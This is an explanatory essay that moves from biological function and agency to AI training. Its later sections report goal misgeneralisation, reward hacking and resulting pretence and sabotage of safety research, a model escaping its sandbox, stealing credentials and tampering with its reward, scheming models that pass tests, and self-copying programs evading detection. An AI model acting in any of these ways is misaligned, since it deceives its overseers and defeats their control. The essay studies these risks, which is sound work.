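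Ashby's machine had only 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of switch settings, and many of them made it stable. A much larger machine could search almost forever if all its switches had to be right at once, like a thief guessing a bank card's PIN without ever learning which digits are correct. Ashby concluded that a brain could adapt in this way only if many of its parts were loosely connected and could keep the settings that worked for them.

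### Present organisation or past selection

*Cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explains purpose by how a system works now. The field grew partly out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted the paths of enemy aircraft (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by *negative feedback*, in which the gap between the present state and the goal directs the system towards closing it. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock doesn't, even though someone made it for a purpose, because its movement isn't directed towards any final state.

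*Selected-effect* accounts define a thing's function by its history instead. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Christopher Boorse objected that a leak in a laboratory hose might release a gas that knocks out the only scientist who could repair it. The leak then persists because it knocked out the scientist, so Wright's definition would make that its function, which seems wrong.

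Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) avoided this problem by tying biological functions to selection. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helped ancestors with hearts survive and reproduce. The leak had no ancestors, so on this account it has no function. The account also explains how an organ can malfunction. A stopped heart is still supposed to pump because of what earlier hearts did, although we could not tell this from its present behaviour alone.

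A behaviour's goal and function can differ. Wright's example is plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant, so constant light is their goal. Wright thought the movement's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, but Okasha says it is more likely to be avoiding predators.

### Swampman and the first mutant

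In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues his work. Davidson argued that Swampman would have no thoughts, because his words and brain states would lack the history needed to give them meaning.

Other philosophers used the story to test accounts of function. Swampman's heart pumps blood just as Davidson's did, but it has no function on a selected-effect account because no selection produced it. A cybernetic account avoids this difficulty. On that account, Swampman's behaviour is goal-directed from the start because he corrects his balance and finds his way home.

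Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman's organs have no functions. They aim to explain what functions are in the real world, where organs descend from earlier organs, and they don't think intuitions about an impossible coincidence can refute their explanation. Likewise, chemists did not discover that water is H₂O by asking what people would call an imaginary liquid that looked like water. Swampman is also a problem for accounts of function that ignore history. If the lightning had given him a heart that couldn't pump, defenders of those accounts would need some other reason to call it defective.

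Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base such standards on how living systems maintain themselves in the present. On this account, Swampman's heart can have a function immediately, because it helps keep him alive, and the heart can fail to perform that function. The account fits hearts better than traits that serve reproduction at the animal's expense. A male widowbird's long tail, for example, attracts mates but does not obviously help to maintain him.

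New mutations raise the same problem in real organisms. In Lenski's experiment, a duplication first let a cell take up citrate when oxygen was present. On a selected-effect account, the new arrangement of genes had no function in that cell, however useful it was. It gained a function only after its effect had helped the cell's descendants spread.

Defenders of the account reply that this is the right answer, because the arrangement was there in the first cell through a copying error, and in later cells partly because it had been useful. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a trait has a function if it tends to help its bearer survive and reproduce, so a useful mutation would have a function immediately. But that kind of function can't explain how the trait got there. Both approaches are reasonable if people say whether they mean a trait's present usefulness or the reason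 it has lasted.

### Trying things out in imagination

In the 1990s Daniel Dennett arranged creatures in a sequence according to how they use trial and error:

- *Darwinian creatures* have fixed ways of behaving, and those with unsuitable ones die or leave fewer young.
- *Skinnerian creatures* try different actions and repeat those that bring rewards.
- *Popperian creatures* try actions in imagination and reject some before carrying them out.
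- *Gregorian creatures*, whom Dennett named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that others have made, such as words.

*E. coli* is a Darwinian creature in its search for food. A Skinnerian creature can improve during its life, but its first mistake may kill it. Dennett named the next group, Popperian creatures, after Karl Popper, who had remarked that imagination lets our hypotheses die in our place. Imagination can do this only if the creature has some inner model of its surroundings that predicts the results of its actions.

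It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an animal has such a model. The hunting spider *Portia* appears to plan a route to its prey, because it makes long detours during which it loses sight of the prey. Okasha describes experiments showing that it chooses each turn by a simple rule based on horizontal lines in its field of view.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson devised a stricter test with two parts. In the first, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then condition it to dislike that food. The rat is acting from habit if it keeps pressing, but its behaviour depends on the outcome if it presses less because it no longer wants the food. In the second, the animal must learn when a different action starts to produce the reward. Dickinson argued that rats pass both parts. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, since an animal could have simple beliefs and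 desires without understanding cause and effect so well.

### How selection can create a reward

A creature that learns from rewards needs some way to tell which results are good. Selection can provide this, as two computer experiments illustrate. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each creature had one neural network that rated its situation and another that chose its actions. The rating network stayed fixed throughout the creature's life, while the action network learned to repeat actions that improved the rating.

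Creatures reproduced when they had enough energy, and their young inherited the starting settings of both networks, with mutations, but nothing their parents had learned. The programmers did not choose which situations would get good ratings. A creature that rated being near predators highly would learn to approach them and probably die. Populations with both learning and evolution tended to last longest, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman suggested that evolution can find a useful rating more easily than a complete set of useful reactions.

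Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) asked which reward would make a learner most successful. In one of their simulations, a learner lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness depended only on how much time it spent not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried many rewards and kept the ones that led to the highest fitness. The best ones also rewarded the learner for not being thirsty, although drinking added nothing directly to its fitness.

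The corners where food and water were found changed from one lifetime to the next, so an inherited route to the food would have been unreliable. A reward for drinking was useful wherever the water was. Because such a reward is only a proxy for fitness, a creature can also pursue it when doing so no longer helps it survive or reproduce.

### When to call something an agent

Goal-directed behaviour need not make something an agent. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes the range of meanings Okasha gives the word. In the weakest sense, an agent is any source of action that is driven from within. In the strongest sense, an agent's actions express intentions it already has. *E. coli* is an agent in the weakest sense but not, as far as anyone knows, in the strongest.

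Biologists also write about organisms as if they were agents trying to maximise their fitness. They may say that a swallow flies south because it wants to escape the cold, when they mean that selection favoured swallows that migrated. Okasha thinks this way of writing can be useful, but only if the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness.

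Some organisms lack this unity. Certain male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying the Y chromosome. This helps the X chromosome spread but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into the sheep to complete its life cycle, so the climbing is explained by its benefit to the fluke rather than to the ant.

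Organisms usually suppress such conflicts well enough for biologists to treat them as single agents. Treating them this way requires unity of purpose, but that unity isn't evidence that the organism wants anything. Okasha gives the example of a worker honeybee that eats eggs laid by other workers. This behaviour may serve the bee's evolutionary interests, but he thinks its nervous system is too simple for it to have that aim.

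Some biologists and philosophers go further and regard agency as a basic feature of all life. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) rejects claims that bodily mechanisms, development or natural selection cannot explain agency, and finds no evidence for such claims. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different*, 2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all organisms risks crediting them with a hidden self-awareness. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such bold claims would need strong evidence but thinks DiFrisco and Gawne criticise too broad a range of views.

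The sceptics are right, at least about *E. coli*, that calling it an agent summarises its behaviour without adding a further cause. Its receptors, enzymes and motors explain how it reaches food, and selection can explain why it has them.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that any agency that machines appear to have comes from the people who made them. That fits a thermostat, whose owner chooses the temperature, better than it fits Ackley and Littman's creatures, because their programmers designed the world and the learning rule but left the ratings to selection.

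### Agents and models of the world

*E. coli* can find food without a model of its surroundings, but an agent with many different goals may need one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. In that paper, a "world model" is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. People also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

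Their proof assumes that:

1. the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
2. the agent has at least two possible actions, and their probabilities of leading to each state don't change;
3. the agent can observe the whole state and does not choose its actions at random;
4. for every goal with up to *n* steps, it succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent.

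Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a green light 70% of the time. It can choose between two goals for 100 presses: getting the green light at most 60 times, or getting it more than 60 times. A competent robot will go for more than 60. If the dividing line is 80, it will go for at most 80. Its choice switches at about 70, so an observer who varies the line can work out the probability from the robot's choices alone.

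In general, if *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, the error is limited by

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, *δ* is 0.1. If *P* is 0.5, the error could be as large as 0.75 for goals with two steps, which makes the estimate useless. The maximum error falls to about 0.075 for goals with 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. An agent that can handle goals with many steps must therefore contain accurate information about its world, whether or not anyone designed it to have a model.

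The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested less reliable agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, but the estimates of the probabilities were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

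In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a similar theorem, arguing that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that such a regulator follows a fixed rule, which might be to take the same action in every state. Their own theorem is stronger because it shows that predictions about what will happen can be recovered from the agent. But it does not show that the agent uses those predictions to plan. The information could be spread across the agent's responses to thousands of different goals, with nothing inside the agent that resembles imagination.

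The assumptions also exclude most real situations, since animals cannot observe everything around them and their surroundings change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to agents that see only part of their world, make random choices or have a narrower range of goals.

Richens and colleagues suggest that the need to get unfamiliar tasks right the first time, perhaps because failure meant death, could have been enough for world models to evolve. Other theories rely on more specific pressures, such as complicated social lives. The theorem by Richens and colleagues makes their suggestion plausible for an animal that must handle many multi-step goals, but it doesn't show which animals faced such demands. Selection could instead have produced separate rules for the few tasks an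 animal usually met, as it seems to have done for *Portia*'s detours.

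## When a system pursues something other than what it was selected for

The best rewards that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for their simulated learner included one for not being thirsty, because the learner could not eat while it was thirsty. If they had then changed the rules so that a thirsty learner could eat, it would still have gone looking for water. What selection favours, what a trait does and what the resulting creature wants can come apart in people too:

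| | What selection favoured | What the trait did | What the creature pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learner | Time spent not hungry | Made it drink, so that it could eat | Water as well as food |
| Taste for sugar | Survival and reproduction | Led people to foods rich in energy | Sweet food |
| Sexual desire | Survival and reproduction | Led to children | Sex |

Water, sweetness and sex are *proxies* for fitness. A creature pursues or responds to a proxy because the proxy was correlated with success in the past, and the creature may keep doing so after the correlation ends.

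### When proxies stop working

For most of human history, sweet food was mainly ripe fruit and honey, and people who liked it got energy they needed. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the same taste now leads people to Oreos. The taste was a good guide to healthy eating until people could manufacture foods to satisfy it.

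Contraception lets people have sex without having children. It does not always lower fitness, since couples who use it to space out their children may raise more of them successfully. But people who have sex all their adult lives and choose to have no children are acting on a desire that humans evolved because it led to children.

An exaggerated cue can provoke a stronger response than the real thing. Biologists call such a cue a *supernormal stimulus*. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and bumpy surface resembled those of a very large female.

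The chicks and beetles may have no goals, because a fixed response to a cue would produce the same behaviour. Humans can plan, so a proxy can affect their behaviour more. They build factories to make sweets, and they invented contraceptives partly to have sex without having children.

### The argument about trained systems

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that AI training could produce a similar mismatch. The paper distinguishes what a system is shaped to do from what it optimises itself. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything, whereas a program that compares possible plans and picks the best does. The paper calls such a program a *mesa-optimizer* if training produced it, and its objective may differ from the score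 that guided the training.

The argument that this will happen in practice goes roughly as follows:

1. Training changes a system according to how well its behaviour scores, without directly specifying what the system should want.
2. Some trained systems will come to pursue goals, because pursuing goals is a good way to score well.
3. More than one goal will lead to high scores in training.
4. Training may produce one of the unintended goals, especially if it is simpler to learn or easier to make progress on.
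5. The system will later meet situations in which the goals conflict, and if it is capable, it will pursue the unintended one effectively.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red. A program rewarded for reaching doors might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would score the same either way. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the program will go to a door only if it learned to look for doors.

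Developers cannot include every future situation in training, so several goals will nearly always fit the training results. It is less certain that ordinary training produces systems with such goals, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions for it were "very poorly understood". The consequences depend on how far the learned goal is from the intended one. For example, a program that looks for red things would do no harm in a building where all the doors stay red.

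Hubinger and colleagues called evolution "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, because it produced brains with goals other than genetic fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy more heavily, but they also think the differences between evolution and AI training make the problem worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Natural selection had to build a brain from that, so it strongly favoured simple solutions. Genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly, so it can store a huge number of ways to appear friendly without making the network friendly.

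This is a possible explanation of friendship, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that biologists are still exploring guesses about how such traits evolved. The larger capacity of gradient descent could also make it easier to learn what developers want. Joe Carlsmith adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that language models learn human concepts such as honesty early on from their training text, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. But a system can understand a concept without caring about it, just as, in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, it can predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk.

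### Is evolution a good guide to training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that genes shape a person's values only indirectly, by building a brain that then learns for decades. If the brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, while natural selection makes one small change to the species per generation. Natural selection cannot correct a particular person's learning when they start to want the wrong things. AI developers usually train the final network, so they influence its behaviour much more directly.

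Pope also rejects the comparison between moving an AI system to a new setting and moving humans from the savannah to the city. Modern people learned their values while growing up in a world with supermarkets, not as hunter-gatherers who later arrived there, so they are more like a fresh copy of the system trained on different data. This is a strong objection to using modern values as an example of a trained system going wrong in a new setting. It is weaker for gull chicks, whose response to red stripes evolved before anyone showed them a painted rod.

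*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) adds that a genome could hardly specify a brain that would reliably want to spread its genes in any environment, so evolution's failure to produce one is only weak evidence that training will fail. The essay also argues that humans are less mismatched than people often claim. Natural selection favours the spread of traits through new individuals, so someone who filled test tubes with copies of their own DNA would gain no fitness. Most people do want a future with people like themselves in it, and a stronger drive to reproduce might have left less time for other things that helped children survive.

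Another difference is that developers can choose the training signal and change it when they dislike the result. Like a breeder, they can add examples, reward something else or discard the system. In *The Standard Analogy*, which presents the debate as a dialogue, the character Simplicia points out that people routinely succeed in training deep learning systems for very specific tasks.

But developers can only correct what they notice. Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that the most important test is whether a system would turn down a real chance to do something catastrophic, and nobody can safely run that test. Developers can also reward the wrong thing because of their own beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. For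 example, if a cleaning company rewards a robot for buying detergent as well as for clean floors, the robot may stockpile detergent.

The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a different objection, to the assumption that a system trained with rewards will automatically come to want reward. A reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward after picking up rubbish, training strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish and reach for it. The robot doesn't need to have an idea of reward for this to happen, let alone value it. Turner's argument does not imply that the robot will learn the goal its developers intended, since it might learn to pick up anything that crinkles, whether or not it is rubbish.

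Pope concludes that we should stop citing evolution altogether once we understand why it turned out as it did and see that those reasons do not apply to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. One reader of *The evolution argument sucks* noted that the basic argument does not need evolution. We cannot tell from a good score how a complicated system achieved it, so we cannot be confident about what the system will do in new situations.

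The objections don't refute that version, and even the critical essay accepts that a selection process can produce creatures with goals other than the ones that would best meet its criterion. But evolution is a poor guide to how often this will happen in AI training, and experiments on trained systems are much better evidence.

### The agent that ignored the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic experiment. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching it and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies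 and obstacles as skillfully as it had been trained to.

This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The system keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to use them for a goal other than the intended one, whereas a simply incompetent agent would get stuck or die. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although it had not been trained to put colour before shape.

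Agents can also learn to pursue a means as if it were an end, even when only the end is rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, but because keys were scarce, every key was worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

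The agent typically ignored the coin, but it still got many coins. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It probably ran into most of these coins on its way to the end of the level.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that putting coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for an agent to find them throughout the level. But to make such changes, developers have to know which goals their training has failed to separate.

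*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to give rare situations more influence on training. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs to the end misses it in half of those levels. The agent misses only 0.05% of the coins, so training for a high average score does little to correct it. *Regret* is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, and minimax-regret training concentrates on the situations where regret is greatest. In theory, an idealised version prevents this kind of goal misgeneralisation, but in experiments existing versions only made it less common.

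### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In *reward hacking*, a system exploits a flaw in how it is scored to get a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Evolved programs often do this with their evaluators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralisation as a closely related idea, but in that case the agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, as happened in CoinRun.

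In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the researchers gave a language model information about reward hacking and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop its Claude models. At the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on every test for misaligned behaviour. It pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged safety research, although no one had trained it to do either.

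Anthropic's researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to the other bad behaviour. The effects of rewarding cheating therefore depended on what the instructions implied about it.

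The 2025 model had received information about how to cheat, so the study did not measure how often ordinary training leads to such results. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately trained a larger model, called Hacker-Opus, on many tasks with flaws it could exploit. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, quotes the company's view that this training was a plausible stand-in for a real training run without the company's usual efforts to prevent reward hacking.

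In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to contain it. It stole credentials and attacked Anthropic's and other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when a researcher asked.

This is a serious problem for anyone who takes Turner's objection to mean that reward-seeking will not happen. One would expect a model whose goal is a high score to steal an answer key or change the reward function. But a model that had learned many separate habits of cheating might also steal the key. The weapons advice is even weaker evidence of motive, since a model that had learned to do whatever it was asked would also give it.

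### Several motives behind the same behaviour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a way to think about this uncertainty. They divide an AI system into *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence what the system does. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will survive, one traces the consequences of each pattern's behaviour and asks how much they contribute to that pattern being selected.

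Their example is a coding agent that gets a reward for passing tests and for pleasing another model that grades its work. Very different motives could produce the same high-scoring behaviour:

| Motive | Why it does well in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Getting reward is what training strengthens | Keep doing whatever is likely to be rewarded |
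| Wants something later, such as long-term power (a *schemer*) | Doing well in training lets it reach a position of influence | Try to gain power when it gets the chance |
| Has many narrower motives (a *kludge*) | Each motive works on some of the training tasks | Depends on the mixture, and may be much the same as in training |

If these three motives predict exactly the same behaviour in training, then by Bayes's rule, observing that behaviour does not change how probable each one is. Judging which is more likely therefore depends on other considerations. A simple motive may be easier for training to find. Many possible long-term goals would turn a system into a schemer, which might make schemers more common. But a schemer has to work out that cooperating now will help it later, and training may favour systems that skip this step.

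A flawed reward puts the intended motive at a disadvantage. As a rough illustration, suppose the intended motive and a motive to cheat start out equally likely, but the intended motive has 2% lower relative fitness in each round. Under the replicator rule, its share would fall from 50% to about 12% after 100 rounds. Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect real training to follow selection this closely, partly because a model may never try a particular way of cheating, and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

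Developers can sometimes tell which motive a model has by changing its situation. In Mallen and Shlegeris's "honest test", they credibly offer the model a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A model that wants reward will accept, even if this leads the developers to retrain it, while one that wants to keep its influence after training will refuse. If developers then discard the models that fail, they select for models with the intended motives, but also for schemers good enough to pass.

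A system's motives affect how it will use greater abilities. Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), argues that a more capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A system with a collection of narrow habits would be less likely to pursue unfamiliar strategies well. Some unintended motives might be manageable. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares them to hunger, which is now relatively cheap to satisfy. If a system wants something harmless, developers could provide it so that the system has no reason to get around their controls.

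The follow-up also says that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on AI motives. People's values come partly from culture and from thinking about what they want, and AI systems with lasting memories might change in similar ways after training. The model is more useful for explaining why good behaviour in training is weak evidence of a good motive than for predicting which motive a particular system will have.

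### Searching faster for the wrong thing

Even a system that does exactly what its evaluator rewards will go wrong if the evaluator has the wrong target. Lo and Zhao prove a theorem about this in their two-action model, where a lineage grows fastest when the share of its members choosing an action matches that action's probability of success. If *p* is the probability and *f* the actual share, the lineage's expected loss of growth per generation is

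*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

When *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.60, as in their example, a lineage that stays at 0.40 loses about 8%. Now suppose the evaluator wrongly treats 0.50 as the best behaviour. Search and learning both move *f* towards 0.50, and the theorem gives three results:

1. The loss as the evaluator measures it shrinks towards zero, just as fast as it would with a correct target. Creating more variants makes it shrink faster.
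2. The lineage's real loss does not shrink to zero. With *f* at 0.50, it stays at about 2% per generation however many variants the lineage tries.
3. The population as a whole can still recover, because a lineage that already has the right behaviour grows faster and eventually takes over.

At first, real performance improves along with the score, since 0.50 is better than 0.40. Once the lineage is close to 0.50, there is almost nothing left to improve by the evaluator's measure.

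Natural selection corrects the population because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually leave, whatever the evaluator's score. But the closer the wrong target is to the right one, the smaller the correct lineage's advantage and the longer the correction takes. These figures follow from the formula if one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour:

| Where the other lineage ends up | Its lasting loss per generation | Generations until the correct lineage is half the population |
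|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (it never changes) | 8.1% | about 114 |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | about 460 |
| 0.58 | 0.08% | about 11,000 |

The first two results follow closely from the assumption that search and learning always move towards the evaluator's target. The third is more informative because it shows that correction requires feedback from outside the faulty evaluator. Lo and Zhao conclude that people should test AI systems' improvements independently before keeping them. The model keeps the target fixed, so it leaves out developers who notice a mistake and revise the target. However, to notice that a target of 0.58 is mistaken, they would need an independent measure that could detect a loss of less than 0.1 per cent per generation.

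## Whether AI systems could evolve outside human direction

Developers can discard an AI system that fails an independent test, but only while they control which systems run and spread. Some biologists and AI researchers think competition or self-copying software could weaken this control, and natural selection would then shape AI systems much as it shapes wild organisms. Others expect people to keep selecting useful and obedient systems.

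### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, which pushes them to adopt whatever works best and to supervise it less. Natural selection may therefore shape AI more than developers' intentions do.
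3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the special circumstances that produce altruism in nature are unlikely to apply to AI.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

"Selfish" describes behaviour and doesn't imply intention. For example, the liver fluke that makes ants climb grass is selfish because it spreads its own genes at the ants' expense. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies may copy it. A careful developer can't prevent this alone. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could eventually last minutes, which would leave little time to notice a harmful trend. He accepts, however, that global coordination could limit the competition.

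The first step is easy to accept, and Hendrycks illustrates it with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as more websites failed to work in it, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome. But Chrome spread largely because it served people better, so a market can meet Lewontin's conditions without favouring selfishness. Hendrycks answers that a product can also spread by only appearing useful, so his conclusion depends on how well buyers can tell useful products from those that only appear so.

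### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a related warning in the journal *PNAS* about *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts two scenarios. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as fit and control reproduction, as they do with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection happens in an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra worked this way inside one computer, and parasites soon evolved there.

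Evolving AI systems could harm people without being cleverer than them. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also argues that animal breeding is a poor comparison. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

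They also warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for ways around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that there are a million self-copying programs and 100 of them are hard to detect. Each sweep by defenders removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 10% of the evasive ones:

| | Ordinary programs | Evasive programs | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
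| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| After two sweeps | 100 | 81 | 45% |
| After three sweeps | 1 | 73 | 99% |

If the survivors then multiply and pass on their evasiveness, the same sweep will hardly work on the new population. This is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. But in the table, three imperfect sweeps still cut a million programs to 74, so defenders who then changed their method would have far fewer to find.

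### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, then draws conclusions that hold only for unguided selection. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, because an animal that attacked people was likely to be killed or kept from breeding.

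They base this on a framework Godfrey-Smith published in 2009, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. It places each population along several dimensions, including how accurately its members copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how much success depends on the members' own traits rather than on luck. A *paradigm* case scores high on all of them. *Marginal* cases include empires, which can grow at one another's expense without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which make copies that don't vary.

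By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems marginal in several ways. Developers borrow from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, so lines of descent mix. A new version may be a large redesign, whereas most steps in biological evolution are small. Above all, people with some foresight choose what to change and what to keep, so the resulting traits depend on what those people want, as with Darwin's pigeon fanciers.

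They call present AI *domesticated*, which in biology usually means that people control reproduction. By this definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control become *feral*. A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, because an army could breed one to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition always reduces safety. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and governments set standards. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand less about how it works than aircraft makers do about planes.

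A clever AI system might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would already have to be selfish, so selection has not explained its selfishness. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks. But training can produce unintended goals without generations of competition, so their reply gives little reassurance about deception in general, and they don't claim that it does.

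### The exchange in *PNAS*

Müller and his co-authors replied in their April paper that AI has no single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights (its trained parameters). A company may select for obedience, but a platform that uses the company's model may select for holding attention, and a criminal may select for avoiding filters.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that breeding does not require a single breeder. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a central plan, and different tastes pull a species in different directions. If someone breeds a harmful AI system, the harm comes from that person's aims, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. Boudry also points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak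 evidence about AI agents, though, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while many agents can run commands and reach other computers.

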